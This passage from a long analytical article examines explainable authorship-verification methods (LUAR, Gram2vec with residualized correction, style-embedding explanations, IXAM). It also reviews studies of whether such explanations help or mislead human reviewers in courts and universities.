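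The network learned its features from its training data, and the researchers warn that this makes it hard to judge how closely those features are tied to one kind of text. A version trained on Amazon reviews ranked the correct Reddit user in its top eight 24 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the version trained on Reddit.

LUAR probably relies mostly on style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) reports that masking all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the training texts usually made only a small difference to how well the network ranked authors, even though it hid nearly half of the text. The study still concludes that LUAR's embeddings contain a little information about topic.

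A newer benchmark, *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), gives more reason for caution. *STEB* compared 40 models on tests of style, and LUAR was among the best overall. But two versions of LUAR scored only about 20 out of 100 at ordering texts by style, a task that sometimes includes a misleading text on the same topic. The best model scored 44, and a simple set of counted features scored 26.

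### Predicting the error

To train the correction, Zeng and colleagues gave each pair of texts a label y, which is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors. The network has to predict the residual, the difference between this label and the cosine:

r = y − s

If two texts by one person have a cosine of 0.20, the residual is 0.80. If different people wrote them, it is −1.20. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predicted residual r̂ and the true one over n pairs:

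loss = (1/n) × Σ (r̂ᵢ − rᵢ)²

For a new pair, the system adds the prediction to the cosine, and the verdict is "same author" if the sum is above a threshold t:

final score = s + r̂

The network's last step keeps every correction between −1 and 1, which is a loose limit. At the 0.5 threshold the researchers use in their examples, the network can produce either verdict for any pair with a cosine above −0.5.

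The network learns from Gram2vec's features as well as LUAR's embeddings, and an attention layer learns how much weight to give each. When the researchers used only the embeddings, the system's AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on Reddit comments and from 0.87 to 0.74 on fan fiction. Attaching the features directly to the embeddings, without the attention layer, helped little. The features are presumably useful because it is hard to predict the error in a score without knowing what went into it. But this also means that a semicolon may affect the final score both through a count that anyone can check and through the network, which nobody can interpret.

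### Accuracy on four collections

The researchers used 50,000 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs from each of four collections. The same person wrote both texts in half of the pairs. The table gives the AUC with LUAR as the neural network. They used a Russian version of LUAR for Pikabu, a Russian website.

| Texts | Gram2vec alone | LUAR alone | Gram2vec with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
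| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu comments | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

With the correction, Gram2vec did much better and came close to LUAR. Zeng and colleagues also tried six other neural networks on the English texts and saw no clear pattern in whether the combined system or the network alone did better. But the combined system seems to do slightly worse, since its AUC was lower in 17 of 22 comparisons and higher in only four. With one network, the combined system's AUC on Reddit was 0.62, slightly below that of Gram2vec alone.

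These tests compared single comments or reviews, with a minimum of only 21 words for Reddit comments. More text would probably help, since Sawant found that LUAR's AUC on blogs rose from 0.76 for single posts to 0.96 for groups of five. The study of residualized similarity doesn't report the error rates at a particular threshold that a court would need.

The correction is also less useful on unfamiliar kinds of text. When trained on Reddit comments, the system had an AUC of 0.81 on Amazon reviews but 0.71 on fan fiction, barely above Gram2vec's 0.69. The version trained on English Reddit comments scored 0.62 on Russian ones, where Gram2vec alone scored 0.65. An examiner with a ransom note might therefore do no better with the correction than without it.

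### Interpretability confidence

Zeng and colleagues measure how much of a verdict the features explain with a figure they call interpretability confidence. It compares the features' contribution with the size of the correction. For a verdict of "same author", they count the features' contribution as the distance between the cosine and its lowest possible value, −1:

confidence = (1 + s) / (1 + s + |r̂|)

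For a verdict of "different authors", they count the distance from the highest possible value, 1:

confidence = (1 − s) / (1 − s + |r̂|)

A confidence of 1 means that the network made no correction. The figure is not the probability that the verdict is right.

The researchers work through two pairs of fan-fiction passages. The first pair, written by different people, consists of a Jedi battle and a story about cats fighting rats. The second pair, written by one person, is about a voice in a mirror and a demon trapped in glass.

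| | Jedi and cats | Mirror and glass |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine from Gram2vec | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Correction | +0.29 | +0.82 |
| Final score | 0.38 | 1.02 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | Different authors | Same author |
| Interpretability confidence | 0.91/1.20 ≈ 0.76 | 1.20/2.02 ≈ 0.59 |

Both verdicts are right, but the features alone would have given the wrong verdict for the mirror passages, since 0.20 is below the threshold. The researchers call the confidence of 0.59 "moderately high" and argue that the features still help to explain the verdict. On Reddit, the average confidence was 0.65.

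### What the confidence figure hides

The formula uses the size of the correction but ignores its direction. In the Jedi and cats pair, the correction raised the score towards "same author", so it opposed the verdict. A correction of −0.29 would have supported the verdict and given a final score of −0.20, but the confidence would still have been 0.76.

The confidence of 0.76 was high partly because the network made a large error. The true residual for this pair was −1 − 0.09 = −1.09, but the network predicted +0.29. If it had predicted about −1, the closest it could get, the verdict would have been much clearer, but the confidence would have dropped to about 0.48.

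The formula also gives similar reversals very different confidence scores. The network's correction moved the mirror passages from 0.30 below the threshold to 0.52 above it, with a confidence of 0.59. If another pair started 0.30 above the threshold, with a cosine of 0.80, a correction of −0.82 would move it to 0.52 below. That reversal would be just as large, but its confidence would be 0.20/1.02, or about 0.20.

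Because a correction is always smaller than 1, every "same author" verdict with a cosine of zero or more automatically gets a confidence above 0.5. The average confidence of 0.65 on Reddit is therefore weak evidence that the features decided most verdicts.

An expert could avoid these problems by reporting the cosine and the correction separately and comparing them with the threshold. For the mirror passages, the features put the score 0.30 below the threshold, and the correction added 0.82. A juror could then see that the features indicated different authors and that the neural network reversed that result.

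### Do the features drive the verdict?

The final score is exactly the sum of the cosine and the correction, but the two parts aren't independent, because the network learns to correct whatever score the features give. If it predicted every residual perfectly, the final score would be:

s + (y − s) = y

If the network were perfect, the cosine would cancel out and the features would have no effect on the verdict. The network is far from perfect, but the system gets closer to this as the network improves.

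If an analyst rewrote the passives in the mirror passages, the cosine might fall from 0.20 to 0.10 while the correction rose from 0.82 to 0.92, leaving the final score at 1.02. The explanation would be right that the passives contributed to the cosine, but the verdict wouldn't have depended on them. To find out whether a verdict depends on a feature, an examiner therefore still has to edit the texts and rerun the system, and Zeng and colleagues report no such test.

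Another of their experiments suggests that some cancelling does occur. They replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, a program that measures features such as readability, vocabulary and emotion. On Reddit, ELFEN alone had an AUC of 0.59 and Gram2vec 0.63, but both reached 0.80 with the correction. On fan fiction, the correction raised ELFEN's AUC from 0.66 to 0.88 and Gram2vec's from 0.69 to 0.87. Using both sets of features improved the uncorrected score slightly, but the corrected system did no better than with one set. The researchers count this as a success because the method can improve different feature sets. One would also expect these results if the corrected system's accuracy came mostly from the neural network and the choice of features mattered little.

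The basis for the network's correction is unknown. The mirror passages share a supernatural prisoner and characters from the *Kingdom Hearts* games, so they probably come from one story. Such pairs may be common in the fan-fiction test, because the collection has fewer than 1.5 stories per author and the researchers split the stories into paragraphs before pairing them. The correction of 0.82 could come from the shared story, which would be topic leakage. A verifier that compared only subject matter would also have given the right verdict on the Jedi and cat passages.

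Showing that the network's internal activity contains information about style wouldn't be enough to explain its score. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) could read features such as punctuation and function-word rates from every layer of all the models they examined, including one with no training in authorship. The presence of these features therefore couldn't explain why one trained model found an author's other texts about four times as often as another.

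### Which features does the reader see?

Nobody can take in 680 features, so Zeng and colleagues show the top five. If v₁ and v₂ are a feature's z-scores in the two texts, they rank the features by one of these rules:

"same author": |v₁| + |v₂| − |v₁ − v₂|

"different authors": |v₁ − v₂|

Neither rule measures a feature's contribution to the cosine, which depends on the product v₁ × v₂. The rule for "same author" comes close. It gives twice the smaller z-score if both texts depart from the average in the same direction and zero otherwise, so features that rank highly tend to have large products too.

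For "different authors", the mismatch is more serious. The top feature for the Jedi and cats pair is the word "further", with z-scores of −0.1 and 5.3. The difference is 5.4, but the product is only about −0.5, the weakest of the five shown. The 5.3 also brings the cosine closer to zero by enlarging the denominator, but the ranking doesn't measure this. All five features have negative products, so other features, which the reader isn't shown, must have outweighed them to make the cosine positive.

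The word "further" also doesn't appear in the published passage about the cats. The printed text may be only an excerpt, or the program may have made a mistake. Either way, a reader can find the discrepancy in seconds because the feature is traceable.

A traceable feature can still be poor evidence of style. The Jedi passage scores highly for adjectives before proper nouns because of phrases such as "vengeful Sith" and "fallen Master", which partly reflect *Star Wars* and its capitalised titles. In the mirror passages, the top shared feature is a preposition followed by punctuation. One passage has "GET UP!" and "I'm up!", while the other has sentences ending in "out" and "of". Gram2vec puts these in the same category, but a linguist might well call them different habits. Two of the other four features reflect use of the passive, so they are hardly separate pieces of evidence.

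For "same author" verdicts, the display also leaves out the differences. A jury that saw five similarities between the mirror passages would naturally assume that these had produced the verdict, even though the features as a whole pointed to different authors.

### What the method offers a court or university

Zeng and colleagues call their results preliminary because they used small samples of the original collections. They also say they haven't built a complete explainable system, since someone still has to decide which features to show, how many, and how to present them to a particular kind of user. Two of them later worked on *IXAM*, a tool for exploring authorship models. In the paper on that tool, Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that residualized similarity offers "no immediate explanation of the correction".

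The method's main advantage over a chatbot's rationale is that it measures how much of the score the features can't explain. For the mirror passages, an expert could tell the court that the features gave 0.20 and an unexplained correction added 0.82. The defence could then argue that the jury should disregard the 0.82. A university could adopt a rule against questioning a student when the correction alone pushed an essay across the threshold.

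An examiner can also leave out the correction and rely on Gram2vec alone, but the result is much less accurate. LambdaG doesn't require this choice because its whole score comes from countable sequences of words.

Other ways of combining a simple model with a neural network would make it clearer what each contributes. In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (2021), the simple model handles the effects of individual features and the opaque one handles only their interactions, while LUAR's correction can draw on anything in the texts. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) assigns each case entirely to one model or the other. The simple model determines which cases to pass on, and people can inspect that step too. With such a verifier, a student could learn whether countable features had determined the whole verdict or had only sent the case to the opaque model. That would be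 easier to contest than a confidence of 0.59.

The weighted combination of Gram2vec and LUAR is even simpler. Each program calculates its own cosine similarity, and the weights are the same for every pair of texts, so LUAR's part of the score can't be adjusted for a particular pair to cancel out the features' part.

### Explanations generated from style embeddings

In *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to make the embedding itself explainable. They trained a language model on 27.4 million texts by more than 1.3 million authors to produce style embeddings, then trained it further alongside a separate model that represents content. A third model reconstructed each text from its style and content embeddings. If the style embedding represents only style, topic can't distort a comparison based on it.

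The generator also learned to use the style embeddings of two texts to say whether they shared an author, and to give reasons. It did the same for content. The researchers gave another language model, QwQ-32B, the right answers for 132,000 training pairs and had it write the explanations. The generator therefore learned from explanations written to support a known answer, as InstructAV did.

In searches for an author's other texts across five collections, the system's first eight choices included the right author 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for LUAR. When the researchers replaced the generator's written judgements with a classifier that gave no reasons, the figure fell to 65.4 per cent, so learning to explain seems to have improved the embeddings. These results are for attribution and can't be compared with the verification scores for residualized similarity.

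They also don't make the explanations faithful. The system ranks authors by the cosine between style embeddings, which it can do without generating an explanation. When the generator compares two styles, it is prompted to give the verdict before the reasons, so the reasons can't have influenced that verdict either. Man and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations were accurate, convincing or faithful. They published one example and acknowledged that the fidelity of the explanations needs further research.

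The example compares two recipe reviews by one person. According to the explanation, both end with a note beginning "Made for", which is true and quite specific. But the notes appear to name events on a recipe website, so other reviewers may have written them too. The explanation also includes the phrase "cooling topping", apparently a garbled reference to Cool Whip, a brand of whipped topping.

According to the published prompt, the generator receives only the two style embeddings, not the reviews. Yet its explanation of the style mentions chicken, beans and lemon juice. If the example came from that prompt, the style embeddings contained some of the subject matter that the method is supposed to remove.

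## How explanations affect the people who decide

An explanation that misdescribes how a verifier works could still be useful if it helped people notice wrong verdicts. Courts and universities count on human reviewers to catch these errors and protect the accused. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong verdict (overreliance) or rejecting a right one (underreliance). An explanation that makes every verdict more convincing reduces underreliance but increases overreliance.

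Suppose that tutors at the hypothetical university whose tool flagged 36 ghostwritten essays and 98 honest ones see only the scores, and clear 49 honest students and, by mistake, 4 cheats. That leaves 81 accusations, of which 40 per cent are correct. If fluent explanations make the tutors trust the tool more, they might clear only 20 honest students and 1 cheat. They would then catch three more cheats but accuse 29 more honest students, and only 31 per cent of the accusations would be correct.

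### Who wrote the mystery post?

In *Who's the Author?*, Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations affect both kinds of mistake. They recruited 95 English speakers online and gave each ten short "mystery posts". For each post, participants saw a paragraph by each of two people and had to say which person had written the post. All three texts came from the same document, so the subject was little help.

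Participants first answered on their own. They then saw an AI system's answer and could change theirs. The system was right about five of the ten posts and wrong about the other five. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups:

- One group saw only the system's answer.
- Another also saw a rationale, in which a language model using the PromptAV prompt compared the post's style with each candidate's.
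- A third saw the answer and two rewrites of the post, one in each candidate's style. The real author's version should need fewer changes.
- The last group saw the answer, the rationale and the rewrites.

No type of explanation raised overall accuracy. In every group, participants' accuracy rose modestly when the system was right and fell when it was wrong. The fall was largest, and statistically significant, among people who saw both explanations (t = −4.23, p = 0.0003). Confidence rose in every group, whether the system was right or wrong, and rose most in the two groups that saw rationales.

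Bao and colleagues also report how often participants corrected a mistake when the system was right, and how often they kept a right answer when the system was wrong. Their wording suggests that the first rate covers only trials where the participant was initially wrong, and the second only trials where the participant was initially right. But their formulas divide by all trials where the system was right and all trials where it was wrong, respectively. The published rates fit the formulas exactly if three groups had 24 people and one had 23, so the counts in this table assume those group sizes.

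| What participants saw | System right: they corrected a wrong answer | System wrong: they kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13 of 120 (11%) | 56 of 120 (47%) |
| Answer and rationale | 17 of 120 (14%) | 59 of 120 (49%) |
| Answer and rewrites | 15 of 120 (13%) | 65 of 120 (54%) |
| Answer and both explanations | 18 of 115 (16%) | 37 of 115 (32%) |

People who saw both explanations were the least likely to keep a correct answer when the system was wrong. They may also have started with fewer correct answers, which would lower their figure in the last column. But starting with fewer correct answers can't explain why their accuracy fell after they saw the system's answer.

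The researchers have only weak evidence for their conclusion that rewrites are a promising way to help people rely on a system appropriately. The rewrite group kept only nine more right answers than the group with no explanation, a difference that could easily come from chance or a better start.

People who saw both explanations also reported the largest drop in mental burden and time pressure, while those who saw only one became slightly more discouraged. A tutor's statement that a tool's explanations make decisions easier is therefore not evidence that the decisions have improved.

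Asking for reasons also made the system itself less accurate. In a preliminary test, the language model Qwen2.5 14B chose the right author 92 per cent of the time when simply asked to choose. When it first compared features using PromptAV, it was right 57 per cent of the time, or 67 per cent when it also had the rewrites. Bao and colleagues accepted the lower accuracy because they needed written reasons to show people, but a court shouldn't accept it.

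Half of the system's answers were wrong, so participants had nothing to gain on average by deferring to it. With a tool that was right nine times in ten, the same deference would raise accuracy, but it would not protect a person wrongly accused because of the tool's error. The participants also had little at stake. They knew that one of the two candidates was the author, whereas a reviewer checking a verification has to consider that the suspect may not be.

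### Describing the regions of an authorship model

*Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned the LUAR model on posts from online discussion sites and wanted to explain its embeddings. They assumed that texts in the same region of the embedding space share a style, and used language models to describe that style.

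The researchers averaged the embeddings of each author's posts and grouped authors whose averages were close together. The centre of each group marks one region. Llama 3 8B then described the style of all 15,822 training posts, and GPT-3.5 shortened the descriptions. After merging similar ones, they had 1,470 features, including "passive voice" and "mathematical equations", though the latter sounds more like a topic than a style.

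For each region, they compared how often a feature occurred there with how often it occurred in the whole training set:

weight = frequency in the region / frequency in all training posts

For example, if 30 per cent of a region's posts contained rhetorical questions, compared with 10 per cent of all posts, the weight would be 3. To explain a new text, the program finds the three nearest regions and takes the top ten features of each. ChatGPT turns these features into a paragraph.

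The regions come from the authorship model, but language models without access to its embeddings wrote the descriptions of them. To check the regions, the researchers scored pairs of texts by their positions relative to the regions' centres, and these scores correlated at 0.79 with the authorship model's own. This calculation doesn't use the descriptions, so the correlation would still be 0.79 if someone shuffled them among the regions.

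The descriptions did less well in a separate test. Three annotators rated features for 40 texts as absent (1), present somewhere (2) or frequent (3). Features from the nearest region averaged 2.41, and those from the least similar region averaged 2.10. The annotators thus found that even features from the wrong region usually applied somewhere in the text, perhaps because descriptions such as "style is declarative" fit almost anything. The descriptions also varied between runs. When the researchers repeatedly asked Llama about one author's posts, its average description took about 20 rounds to settle, but the main experiments used a single round.

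### Higher agreement among annotators

The researchers then had four freelance annotators match each text to one of three candidates, sometimes with the explanatory paragraphs and sometimes without. The table covers only the texts that the authorship model had matched correctly.

| Annotator | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 83% |
| 2 | 43% | 83% |
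| 3 | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 43% | 71% |

The average rose from 57 to 77 per cent. The model was wrong about a fifth of the test texts, and the annotators failed to find the right candidate for those texts with or without explanations. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations either had no effect in these cases or misled people.

The disputed text and the model's choice will usually be close to the same regions, so their descriptions will be similar. An annotator could pick the model's choice by matching the descriptions, and this would work just as well when the model was wrong. The gain therefore doesn't show that explanations help people judge whether a model is right.

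The samples were also tiny. Judging by the design, each annotator had about ten texts with explanations and ten without, so each percentage probably comes from six or seven texts. One different answer would change it by 14 points or more. The annotators saw different texts in the two conditions, and the texts with explanations may have been easier.

Explanations had a larger effect on agreement between annotators, which the researchers measured with Cohen's kappa:

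κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that two people agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.03 without explanations and 0.45 with them. If people chose each of the three candidates equally often, they would agree by chance on a third of texts, and these kappas would correspond to agreement on about 35 and 63 per cent of texts.

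This is evidence that the explanations influenced people, though possibly towards the wrong answer. Two tutors who read the same misleading paragraph about a student's essay may well agree and both be wrong. If all three members of a misconduct panel have read the same rationale, the panel shouldn't count their agreement as three independent opinions.

### Exploring the model with IXAM

IXAM, a tool by Alshomary and colleagues, shows the user a two-dimensional map of authors' embeddings and lets them choose which regions to examine. The map places the mystery author and three candidates among about 2,250 Reddit users. When the user zooms in on a region, GPT-4o reads texts by up to ten authors from it and lists the style features they share. Gram2vec, which counts grammatical features, supplies a second list. The user can then choose a feature and highlight the passages that contain it in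 the mystery author's and candidates' texts.

GPT-4o adds uncertainty at two points. Its first prompt asks for a set number of features that the authors have in common, but includes no texts by other authors for comparison, so the model may list features that are common among Reddit users in general. GPT-4o also picks the passages meant to show each feature, so one model supplies both the claim and the evidence for it. Users can at least read these passages. The online demonstration, *Author Attribution (AA) Explainability Tool*, also helps them tell the two kinds of features apart by highlighting GPT-4o's in yellow and Gram2vec's, which anyone could recompute, in blue.

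The map also introduces error because reducing an embedding to two dimensions distorts distances. Authors who look close together on the screen may be further apart in the model.

In the published example, the model matches the mystery author with a candidate who also uses exclamation marks, expresses uncertainty and addresses the reader directly. Both also write about ordered dictionaries in the programming language Python, but this shared topic isn't among the top features shown. The model may have ignored the topic, since its developers trained it to represent style rather than content, but a user can't tell from the highlighted features.

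Three graduate students who knew the field each did five tasks with fixed descriptions like those in the earlier study, then five with IXAM. In each task, they had to say whether the model's answer was right. It was right in three of the five tasks in each set.

The students made 13 correct judgements out of 15 with each tool. The model's answer was wrong in six of the 15 cases, and the students caught at least four of those errors. The test is far too small to show that either tool helped. The students had to check the model's answer, whereas the annotators in the earlier study had to find the author. Being asked whether an answer is wrong may itself encourage people to look for errors, though the study didn't test this.

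IXAM did affect the students' confidence in their judgements. On a scale from 1 to 5, their confidence averaged between 4.7 and 5.0 when the model was right and between 3.0 and 3.5 when it was wrong. With the fixed descriptions, confidence hardly differed between the two cases. Alshomary and colleagues take this as a sign that IXAM's explanations made less sense when the model was wrong. Such doubts could prompt a reviewer to check again. But all the students used IXAM second, after one of its developers had demonstrated it, so practice may have contributed. The researchers also warn that IXAM's explanations may not be faithful.

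### Judges, jurors and other reviewers

None of these three studies recruited forensic linguists, judges or teachers. The closest evidence for universities is the Deakin test of Turnitin's tool, which didn't isolate the effect of explanations.

In research on other tasks, underreliance on a computer's advice was more common than overreliance, according to a review cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The paper also cites a study in which doctors changed correct diagnoses to match an AI system's suggestions. According to work summarised in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. This favours explanations based on traceable features, which a tutor can check quickly.

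Judges, too, vary in how they respond to algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and other research in which they often overrode such advice. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, possibly because they made better use of information it didn't have. A judge reviewing a model's authorship verdict might also have evidence the model lacked, such as phone records or witness statements.

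*Escaping the “Interpreter’s Trap”* argues that judges who depart from an algorithm's output bear more of the burden of justifying the decision, and that an explanation can give them a convenient reason to follow the algorithm. This is an argument rather than a finding about how judges behave. A university tutor could easily face the same pressure.

The best evidence on jurors concerns human experts. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, had 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about DNA. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to convict. In the last of three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a clear, confident explanation or a more muddled one with the same content. The clear version made the expert seem more knowledgeable but had no overall effect on verdicts.

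The link between satisfaction and convictions may therefore arise partly because jurors who already favour conviction like the explanation more. But the muddled version was still fairly satisfying, so the experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect from a bigger difference in clarity. The experiment gives some reason to worry about a language model's fluent prose, but doesn't show that such prose would change a verdict.

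Replacing the prose with a likelihood ratio creates a different problem, since people may not use the ratio the expert reports. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, asked people for the odds before and after they watched an expert testify. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the ratio each person effectively used. For example, someone whose odds rise from 1:10 to 1:1 has used a ratio of 10, even if the expert reported 100.

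When the expert explained what the likelihood ratio meant, slightly more people used the reported figure. But the explanation didn't reduce the share whose answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy (treating a ratio of 100 as 99 per cent certainty). *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers and found that they didn't answer that question.

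Better evidence on explanations in court may come from Responsible AI UK, a research programme that is preparing two mock trials to test whether explanations of AI evidence survive cross-examination.

### Helping reviewers find errors

A rationale for "same author" usually lists similarities. It could also show the strongest differences, but studies disagree on whether presenting both sides helps. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), giving people evidence for and against each option didn't improve their decisions, and they engaged with it only superficially. An earlier study had found otherwise. A university could have tutors write the best argument for the student's innocence themselves, which is harder to do superficially than reading one, but it would have to test whether this helped.

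Reviewers also need to know how common each feature is, and shouldn't rely on an expert's impression. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how often features occur were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. Suppose a suspect always uses a certain spelling, and an expert estimates that 5 per cent of other writers do too. If the true figure is 25 per cent, the likelihood ratio is 4, but the expert would report 20. A tool could avoid this by printing the frequency beside each feature and naming the collection of texts it came from.

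If part of a score has no explanation, the reviewer should see that part separately, which residualized similarity makes possible. It is not known whether tutors would act on it.

Explanations that address a particular kind of error may work better than general ones. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports such a benefit in an experiment on parole decisions, although the researchers simulated both the AI's advice and the explanations. The equivalent in authorship verification would be a warning that two letters share a subject, along with the score after someone rewrites one of them on a different subject.

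Reviewers could also record their own opinion before they see the tool's. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) recommends blind assessment to limit the influence of users' expectations on authorship systems. Deciding first is not enough to prevent overreliance, since Bao and colleagues' participants did so and still gave up right answers. But if a tutor saw nothing odd about an essay until they read the tool's rationale, the student can use the record to show this at a hearing.

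A university can measure how well its tutors catch the tool's errors by giving them old essays that the tool flags but the university knows are honest, mixed with essays swapped in from other students. It could show half of the tutors the tool's rationale and the rest only the score. If the tutors with rationales cleared 10 of 50 honest essays and the others cleared 25, the university should stop showing the rationales, even if tutors liked them.
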